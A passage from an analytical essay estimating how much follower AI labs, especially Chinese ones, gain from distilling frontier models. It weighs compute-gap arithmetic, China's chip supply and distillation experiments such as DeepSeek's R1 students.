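Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by $\beta_c=0.79$. At equal compute, the log-odds are 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{0.69/0.79}\approx 7.5$. By the same conversion, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as a small developer, and Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient. Within a single company, after allowing for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

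How much each factor matters depends on whether we look at the best models or the cheapest ones. The table divides two changes in log-odds into their sources (the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding).

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Cheapest model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
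| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, improvement comes mostly from more compute. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would account for more than the whole improvement between the two. Methods matter much more for models that use little compute. Nvidia's Minitron 4B used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to the reduction. Mertens and colleagues report that, with smaller developers included, the compute needed for the same score fell almost 8,000-fold.

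The 50-fold and 8,000-fold figures are less reliable than the averages because each compares only two models. Adding hundreds of models to a search for the one that used the least compute can lower the minimum but never raise it, and an unusually lucky or well-tuned model will set that minimum. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because 770 of the leaderboard models are versions of 211 base models.

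The estimate of shared progress is also uncertain. The whole 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, and there is no further gain in the third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain is about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Part of the "shared" progress may therefore be small developers adopting practices that the major ones already had.

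### What "shared" progress includes

The period effect $\delta_t$ includes every improvement that the average developer made, whether the idea came from a frontier lab, a university, DeepSeek or elsewhere. It also includes gains from distillation if many developers adopt it at about the same time. If one company distills more than the rest, the benefit is counted in that company's effect instead, and Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible ingredients of a company's secret sauce.

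Minitron 4B is an example. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia cut down its own 15-billion-parameter model and trained what was left to imitate the original. The regression's compute figure for Minitron is almost exactly six times its 4.2 billion parameters times its roughly 90 billion training tokens, so it leaves out the compute Nvidia used to train the larger model. Both models belong to Nvidia, but if a follower distilled a frontier lab's model, the regression would also count the result as the follower's own efficiency. Distillation can save a lot of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

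The same regression results are therefore compatible with followers depending heavily on the frontier labs or not at all. Followers would have had the 7.5-fold gain without those labs if universities had invented everything behind it, but if the labs had invented it all, followers would have had to wait until someone else made the same discoveries. The frontier labs were active in all three periods, so the study has no period without them for comparison.

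Estimates of progress in methods can also be biased by how labs choose their compute. Labs decide how much to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so compute and the quality of methods are related. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the bias can go in either direction. If labs with better methods train on more data, some of the methods' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If labs use better methods to train on less data, the estimate is too high. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

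Whitfill also suggests, from a rough first calculation, that a well-known 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others may exaggerate the rate of progress about ninefold. The company effects in the newer regression help by removing lasting differences between companies, but they can't remove differences between one company's successive models.

The speed of progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the Epoch author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examines how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its author expects about a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This catch-up rate is the most important one for followers, and it already includes whatever they learn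 from the leaders. The same uncertainty applies when converting a difference in compute into months of lag.

### Innovations that work best at large scale

Some methods save a larger percentage of compute in larger training runs, whereas this section has so far assumed that a better method saves everyone the same percentage. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of $10^{25}$.

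In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new techniques to test whether the compute each innovation saves depends on scale. Most innovations gave modest savings that didn't change with scale. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, to Transformers, the type behind most current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

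Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size against the amount of data (the "Chinchilla" rule) reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and the innovations they treat as independent of scale reduced it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that the total gain since 2012 was under 100-fold for very small training runs.

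The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions were extrapolated as far as $10^{23}$ operations from experiments that stopped at about $10^{18}$. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the present figure. Mertens and colleagues tested for scale-dependence by letting the effect of compute vary between periods. The estimated effect was a quarter larger in the last period than in the first, as scale-dependence would predict, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

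If the pattern is real, published ideas are worth less to small developers than to large ones. Suppose the compute saving from a new method doubles with each tenfold increase in a developer's compute. A method that cuts a frontier lab's compute needs 16-fold would cut them 8-fold for a follower with a tenth of the compute and save nothing for a university group with a ten-thousandth. Publishing the method would widen the gap between them, even though all three can read the paper. The access effect and the meek-models simulation would then overstate the prospects of the smallest developers, while well-funded followers such as Alibaba would lose much less of the benefit.

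Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from an earlier version of the Transformer results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up, but every 13 months for anyone who stayed at $10^{18}$ operations. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at large scale, because it seems to reach a lower ceiling on small models, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

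Followers, including mid-sized ones, might also have to wait for larger labs to discover methods whose benefits depend on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that a method may look useless in small experiments, so only a lab with plenty of compute finds out that it works. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, showed little benefit in the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew.

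However, followers can make discoveries of this kind themselves. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson classes the most important methods behind V3 as scale-dependent, and DeepSeek itself had developed one of them, multi-head latent attention.

Gundlach and colleagues find slow progress at small scale, which seems to conflict with the very large savings in the regression study's cheapest models. The most likely explanation is that Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data fixed and tested only pretraining, whereas small models on the leaderboard also benefited from better data, fine-tuning and distillation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) attributes most pretraining progress since 2019 to data, though it leaves open whether data improvements also work best at large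 scale. If this explanation is right, small developers have gained most from better training data, which a stronger model can supply.

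## Estimates from the difference in computing power

American labs have much more compute than Chinese ones. We can estimate how far ahead that advantage alone should put them, then compare the result with their actual lead. If Chinese labs are closer behind than the compute gap predicts, something else must be helping them, and training on American models' outputs is an obvious candidate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of this kind in October 2026.

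According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and past increases in capabilities with compute suggest that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that IFP derived the 13-month figure from ECI and that IFP puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months. IFP attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation.

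### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose a leader and a follower use equally good methods, but the leader has $R$ times as much compute. If effective compute at the frontier doubles every $T$ months, the follower now has what the leader had $\log_2 R$ doublings ago. Its lag is therefore

$$\text{lag from compute alone}=T\log_2 R$$

A sixteen-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies that each doubling corresponds to $13/4=3.25$ months. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers therefore equal two doublings, or a fourfold increase in compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison makes some sense because, according to Interconnects, most distillation uses a lot of a stronger model's compute to produce a few high-quality pieces of training text.

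IFP's estimate of dependence is then a subtraction:

$$\text{dependence}=T\log_2 R-\text{observed lag}=13-6.5=6.5\ \text{months}$$

Subtracting one uncertain number from another of similar size magnifies the relative error. If $T$ were 2.5 months instead of 3.25, the lag predicted from compute alone would be 10 months and the dependence would be 3.5 months. If $T$ were 4 months, they would be 16 and 9.5 months. Changing the doubling time by less than 25% changes the dependence by almost 50%.

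With a doubling time of 3.25 months, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The leader's growth rates in the "meek models" simulation multiply to almost the same, 14-fold a year, or a doubling time of 3.15 months. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but how fast methods improve is very uncertain.

Another rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so $T$ would be between 3.6 and 7.2 months, and a sixteen-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. Subtracting the observed lag of 6.5 months would give a dependence of 8 to 22 months. The lower end almost agrees with IFP. The upper end is hard to believe because it implies that effective compute grows only about 3.2-fold a year, while spending and better hardware alone multiply the leader's compute by five each year in the simulation.

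MIRI's work on catch-up progress suggests a different way to convert a compute gap into time. In three of the capability bands it examined, the compute needed to reach a fixed level fell 16- to 26-fold a year, halving every 2.6 to 3 months. At the 60-fold rate in the title, it would halve every two months. At these rates, a follower whose compute stayed fixed at a sixteenth of the leader's current level would match today's frontier in 8 to 12 months. This is similar to IFP's figure, but it is a catch-up time rather than a lag. It already includes whatever followers gain from distillation and from the leaders' ideas, so a follower working alone would take longer.

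Any such conversion also goes out of date when the frontier changes speed. By the ECI figures given earlier, the frontier used to gain 14 points a year, but it gained 14 in the five months to November 2026. If that pace lasts and a doubling of compute still adds the same number of points, $T$ falls to about 1.4 months, and sixteen-fold compute is worth only five and a half months. The same gap in points would also mean a shorter lag, so the dependence would fall from 6.5 months to less than three, even though the followers would be copying as much as before. The fourfold gain in compute would not change, so it is the more durable way to state IFP's result.

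### Where China's compute comes from

The ratio $R$ is as important as the doubling time, and it depends on the number of Chinese chips, which nobody can count directly. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Heffernan gives IFP's estimates for the end of 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.7 million | 37% |
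| Smuggled chips | about 1 million | 22% |
| Chips rented in overseas data centers | about 1 million | 22% |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million | 19% |
| Total | about 4.6 million | 100% |

IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with rented compute rising fastest, to 2.8 million.

The legal imports include many chips not intended for AI. 80,000 Hours notes that the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. Chinese companies then bought more than a million graphics cards, made for gaming and design, that fall just under the export limits.

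Renting chips is legal under the older rules, which restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them remotely. ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, though most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. According to an earlier IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's embassy has called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

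Even Chinese-made AI chips need foreign parts. AI chips require specialized, very fast memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, makes this year contain Chinese memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

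Most of China's compute depends on the United States, but not on frontier labs. The suppliers are Nvidia, which designs chips, and data center companies that rent them out. A policy against distillation would not affect this supply, nor would one against chip rentals affect distillation.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much American chips help Chinese labs. If China had only its 1.7 million domestic H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million, it would have 2.7 times less compute. That difference is 1.4 doublings, or nearly five months at IFP's conversion rate, so the lag from compute alone would rise from 13 months to almost 18. By this estimate, American chips matter nearly as much to Chinese labs as distillation does.

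However, the two effects can't simply be added together. Fist and colleagues point out that the smaller a student model is relative to its teacher, the less it can gain from distillation. Chinese labs with fewer chips would have to train smaller models, so they would also gain less from the outputs they collect from American models.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a higher estimate for rented chips alone. It puts them at a fifth of China's compute, and at a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, where their share is larger because rented clusters are much bigger than domestic ones. A US rule issued in November 2026 could remove most of this rented compute. But by the formula, losing a third of its compute would set a developer back by only about two months, and losing a fifth by about one.

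The likely explanation is that ChinaTalk's six months measure a delay in compute rather than capability, since the article describes them as months of "compute lead". By IFP's figures, China's compute supply takes a little over a year to double, so losing a third of it sets the supply back seven or eight months, and losing a fifth sets it back about four. The delay in capability is shorter, here by a factor of about four, because better methods continue to arrive in the meantime.

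### How much the count matters

Smuggling is the hardest source to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's compute at the time.

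China's total computing power is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, a difference of 1.4 doublings. Even if the American total is held fixed, the predicted lag varies by more than four and a half months across this range.

A larger problem is deciding which ratio of American to Chinese computing power to use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* mentions a threefold American advantage in the number of chips, before accounting for the better quality of American chips. In the Epoch AI data that Heffernan cites, the US has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has just over 14%, a ratio of about five. Fist and colleagues used a ratio of ten in August 2026, and IFP used sixteen in October. For the production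 of new computing power, Fist and colleagues give a ratio of between 50 and 100.

These figures measure different things, so not all of them conflict. For example, the American total includes chips belonging to companies that don't train frontier models. Sources also differ on what IFP's ratio of sixteen measures. ChinaTalk describes it as a ratio between top labs, 80,000 Hours as a ratio between countries, and Heffernan as a ratio of training compute. The table shows how many months of lag each ratio would imply if compute were the only factor.

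| American advantage in compute | $T=2.5$ months | $T=3.25$ months | $T=4$ months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (share of world total) | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 (IFP, August) | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| 16 (IFP, October) | 10.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 (production, lower figure) | 14.1 | 18.3 | 22.6 |

Subtracting an observed lag of 6.5 months gives estimates of dependence from slightly below zero to 16 months. The extremes are unlikely, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to what one lab can do, and the production ratio excludes the American chips that Chinese labs already have. But even the middle two rows, which come from the same think tank two months apart, differ by 2.2 months.

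The August report also used a longer observed lag, about 8 months. A tenfold computing advantage with a doubling time of 3.25 months would give a lead of 10.8 months, leaving only 2.8 months to attribute to distillation. Fist and colleagues nevertheless thought that countering distillation could add about 7 months to the lead, a figure they took from an American industry estimate, not from the compute ratio. For a tenfold advantage to produce the resulting 15-month lead, each doubling would have to take 4.5 months.

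A single lab's compute probably matters more for capability than the national total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses this to explain how China could be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute. American compute is divided among many companies. The paper estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in a single project, the ratio of a leading American lab's compute to that project's would be lower than the current ratio between labs, even if China got no new chips. CSIS makes a similar argument, judging that China had access to enough chips to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000.

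American labs serve far more customers than Chinese labs do, and the chips they use for this aren't available to train new models. If Chinese labs devote a larger share of their chips to development, a ratio based on total compute overstates the American advantage. But many Chinese-made chips are in clusters too small for the largest training runs, so a simple count of H100-equivalents understates the advantage.

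### What else the remainder contains

Even if the ratio and the doubling time were both exactly right, the 6.5 months would be only what is left after subtracting the observed lag, so it would include anything that makes Chinese models better than expected from their compute.

The most important alternative explanation is the followers' own efficiency. If Chinese labs had invented methods that made their compute twice as effective as the Americans', that would account for 3.25 of the 6.5 months. A fourfold advantage would account for all 6.5. In the study of 809 language models discussed earlier, models from a single company often differed in compute efficiency by much more than fourfold, so a gap of this size would not be surprising.

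There is some evidence for such an advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. It points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers acknowledge as genuine. But the calculation depends on whether Chinese labs are more inventive than American ones, which these innovations don't establish. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that they are. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese innovations also spread to American labs, which cancels part of their effect on the gap. If American methods are better, the subtraction understates how much help Chinese labs get.

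The 13-month estimate is closer to the lag without distillation than to the lag without the leaders, because the formula assumes that the follower has the leader's methods and lacks only its compute. Such a follower can't distill, but it can still read papers, hire staff and learn which ideas work, or it can invent equally good methods itself. Without the leaders, its methods might also be older. If they were a year older, and methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the follower would lose another 1.5 doublings, or almost five months, and its lag would be about 18 months.

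Unreleased models shift the estimate in the opposite direction, because compute determines when a lab can build a model, not when it releases it. ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American labs hold finished models back for longer. Adding those two months would increase the observed lag from 6.5 to 8.5 months and leave 4.5 months to attribute to distillation.

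Besides using subtraction, IFP calibrated the effect of distillation against the little evidence available, according to ChinaTalk, such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on the outputs of its own R1. Those experiments don't involve the American lead, so if they alone had produced the 6.5 months, the calculation would have predicted a lead of 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months, and the benchmarks would have confirmed that prediction.

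That would be impressive, but I would be wrong to pretend the two results are clearly separate.

The experiments measured how many more problems a small model solved after learning from a teacher model from the same company. Converting that gain into months of lead for China's largest models requires several more assumptions. ChinaTalk's account doesn't explain them, and anyone choosing them would already know what result would match the benchmarks. The R1 results make a large effect plausible, but it is safer to treat the 6.5-month figure as a remainder than as an independent measurement.

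### Other estimates

Several experts have given figures of their own, though they don't all remove the same kind of help.

| Estimate | What followers would lose | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2026 | Distillation | 6.5 months |
| Industry estimate in Fist and colleagues | Distillation | about 7 months |
| Saif Khan, in the Hindustan Times | Distillation | almost 3–6 months |
| ChinaTalk | Every benefit of following closely | about 7 months |

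These estimates agree more closely than we would expect given the uncertainties above, partly because they are not independent. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, and ChinaTalk adjusts IFP's October estimate. The industry estimate comes from a sector that wants the government to act against distillation.

ChinaTalk's figure also seems low for what it covers. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of 13–14 months without fast-following, at most a month longer than IFP's estimate, which removes only distillation. This implies that also removing the other channels, such as purchased data and theft, would add very little to the lag.

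Anson Ho of Epoch AI is more cautious about how far copying can go. Some of the labs that quickly followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models used several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ho still thinks the effects of copying are probably too small to bridge the compute gap. If "several times" means three to five, copying would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to between twofold and a little over threefold. At IFP's conversion rate, that reduction is worth five to seven and a half months, so Ho's view is still compatible with IFP's estimate.

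Just after Moonshot released K3, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, took a different approach and roughly estimated how much each factor had contributed to the model. *America First*, an essay on whether the US could slow AI development alone, uses his breakdown to argue that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere. Its author does not know how confident Leech is in the numbers. Such breakdowns are also difficult because compute and efficiency multiply each other. A lab with four times the compute that uses it twice as efficiently has eight times the effective compute, and there is no single correct way to divide the eightfold increase between the two. Counting in doublings avoids this problem, since two of the three doublings come from compute and one from efficiency.

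Tom's Hardware reports that a successful crackdown on distillation could widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine, but gives no source for the estimate. IFP's estimate is 13 months, though both could be right because the lag would grow only gradually after followers lost access.

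## Experiments that train one model on another's outputs

Estimates based on computing power infer the contribution of distillation by subtraction. Training experiments can measure it more directly, by comparing a student model's scores with those of the same model trained another way. The gains are large, especially in mathematics, but much smaller when the comparison model has had its own reinforcement learning. The experiments also show that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

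### DeepSeek's R1 students

The best-known experiment is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5) and Meta (Llama) on them. It did not use reinforcement learning on these fine-tuned models.

The table gives the Qwen students' scores on three tests. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, MATH-500 has 500 mostly easier problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

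| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%. Larger students got closer to the teacher on every test.

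AIME scores are noisy because each contest has only 30 problems. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter student repeatedly on AIME 2024, single runs scored from 60% to 80% and averaged about 71%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter student and got 52.3%, give or take 6.3 points. The gains are far too large to be noise, but a difference of a few points between two students is weak evidence that one is better.

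Hindustan Times reported on a study published in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, in which a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. The number of examples matches the January 2025 experiment, so the study probably retested one of that experiment's student models.

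Distillation has improved since then. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 84.7% for a 7B student from Nvidia and 86.0% for an 8B student that DeepSeek trained on outputs from a later version of R1. The original 7B student scored 55.5%. The teachers, the training data and some of the starting models have changed, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of them.

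### Converting the gains to compute

Epoch AI converts the R1 results into compute by comparing the students with ordinary models that had more pretraining. Let $s(C)$ be the score that ordinary models of one family reach with pretraining compute $C$. If a distilled model with compute $C_d$ scores $s_d$, the gain is

$$k=\frac{s^{-1}(s_d)}{C_d}$$

which is how many times more compute an ordinary model would need for the same score. On GPQA, Epoch AI finds a gain of several times. On MATH, the gain is several orders of magnitude.

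The compute-based estimates use a rate of 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, a threefold gain equals about five months and a hundredfold gain about 22 months. The same student models can therefore support very different claims about how many months distillation moves a follower forward.

The MATH figure is so large partly because ordinary models gain little from extra size on that test. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), Alibaba's 7B mathematics model scores 65.7% on the hardest MATH problems, and the 72B version, with ten times as many parameters, scores only six points higher, at 71.6%. The distilled 7B student scores 78.4%. Matching it by size alone might take an extremely large model, if it is possible at all. Pretraining is therefore an inefficient way to teach a model to solve contest problems, but this doesn't mean that distillation improves a general model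 as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes only fine-tuning on generated samples, so these gains did not require the teacher's full probabilities. Epoch AI, however, says in a note that the results used them.

Epoch AI bases a broader measure on Olmo 3, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. However, this limit applies only to the comparison with those rival models. If those models had also learned from stronger ones, the comparison would leave out what they had already gained from distillation.

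Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation could give a several-fold gain across a broad range of skills, though probably less than tenfold. This is consistent with the fourfold gain behind the 6.5-month estimate, but the evidence is too rough to distinguish fourfold from twofold or eightfold.

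### Compared with reinforcement learning

A developer that can't train on a reasoning model's outputs can still train its own reasoning model with reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek tried this on the same 32B Qwen model, running RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems.

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Hu, Lu and colleagues used the same starting model for a much smaller experiment. They had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each, then fine-tuned the starting model on all the answers, including the wrong ones (about 15%). They compared the result with three models that other groups had trained by RL on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

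| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 70.1% | 34.9% |
| RL alone, by DeepSeek | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| RL alone, best of the three other groups on each test | 50.6% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 920 answers from R1 | 61.2% | 93.8% | 60.0% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The distilled model scores highest on every test, but the size of its lead depends on which model it is compared with. On GPQA, DeepSeek's student scores 27 points above the untrained model and 7 points above the model DeepSeek trained by RL. RL alone produces about half of the student's gain on AIME, three-quarters on GPQA and nine-tenths on MATH. These fractions are approximate because the scores come from two sets of evaluators. Epoch AI's compute figures therefore include a large benefit from learning to reason at all, which a follower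 could get without a teacher, though with more compute.

Distillation takes much less computing power than RL. In the RL run that produced R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without any worked examples, DeepSeek's full-size model made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that RL on smaller models needs enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. It adds that going beyond existing capabilities may require stronger base models and more RL.

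A follower can get most of the benefit from a small number of examples. On all three tests, the 920 answers gave at least four-fifths of the gain that 800,000 examples gave. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) reports that a 1.5B student trained on 131,000 open examples, including wrong answers to learn what to avoid, scored 83.1% on MATH-500, compared with 83.9% for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

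So little text helped so much partly because the model could already solve 47% of the AIME problems before distillation if it had eight tries at each. Hu and colleagues also found that the distilled model wrote about twelve times as much per problem as before, and that it often questioned its own work and switched approaches, as R1 does. When they stopped it from writing words such as "wait" and "perhaps", its score fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than R1's vocabulary. Part of the improvement comes with higher running costs, because the model writes more per problem.

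Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison between RL and copying in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They trained a 1.5B mathematics model by RL, which raised its test score from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the RL-trained model's correct answers, and it scored 74.2%. Imitation thus transferred 95% of the gain without repeating the RL. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%.

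### Strong, weak and self-generated teachers

The two teachers in that experiment had the same size and origin and differed only in RL. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a similar contrast in a different task, writing structured summaries of articles. Two 8B models, one trained to reason and one not, each taught a student with fewer than a billion parameters, using about 400 articles. The reasoning model's student improved by 18.7 points, while the other student improved by 0.6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

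More capable models are not reliably better teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that models with 671 and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ, a 32B model from Alibaba. R1 was a poor teacher for a 3B student, and a 4B teacher could be ineffective for a 14B student. Teachers from an unrelated family, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, often gave worse results, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the students.

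*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also suggests that a student has to be able to follow its teacher. For a 0.6B student, correct solutions in its own style gave a training signal two to three times better aligned with success than outside teachers. For a 1.7B student, an 8B outside teacher gave the best signal on one of the tests. These results measure the quality of the training signal, not final scores.

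Choosing only material that is easy for the student would also be a mistake. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) warns that filtering out unfamiliar reasoning steps discards the teacher's most valuable contributions, such as an unexpected way of breaking down a problem. A good teacher's outputs apparently have to be comprehensible to the student while still containing something new to it.

Weaker teachers can help in pretraining too. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the size and training of the teacher and student models and found that teachers smaller than the student, or trained on less text, could still improve the student. With large amounts of training text, teachers the same size as the student did better than larger ones.

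A company's own model might even be good enough to serve as the teacher. CTGT, which markets AI to the finance industry, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in two ways to reason about financial questions. One version learned from DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the other received hints about its mistakes and learned from its own corrected answers. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that the two versions did equally well in every repetition of the experiment. The self-taught version scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test, slightly above Kimi K3's 81.9%.

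A vendor reported this result, and other evidence only partly supports it. *π²* (2026) fine-tuned the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on questions about long documents. At low reasoning effort, training on its own answers raised the model's average score from 38.0 to 42.4, as much as training on answers from larger teachers did. At high effort, training on its own answers gave no improvement, and *π²* concludes that stronger teachers matter for tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Kim and colleagues' near-zero result for self-teaching in mathematics is consistent with this.

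CTGT's comparison with K3 also limited each answer to 8,000 tokens, which could penalize models that reason at length. The safest reading is that self-teaching can replace an outside teacher when a model already has the necessary skills but needs to apply them more consistently. Self-teaching is much less likely to work on tasks at the limit of the model's abilities.

Losing the very best teacher may hurt followers less than the R1 results suggest. Several of these studies found that a weaker but still good teacher worked as well or better, and open-weight models can be such teachers. But a teacher seems to be good enough only if it has been through successful RL itself or has learned from a model that has.

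### How much a better start is worth

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that frontier outputs mostly prepare a model for RL, and that the big gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in RL, and that developers can't buy another model's answers instead because the attempts have to come from the model in training.

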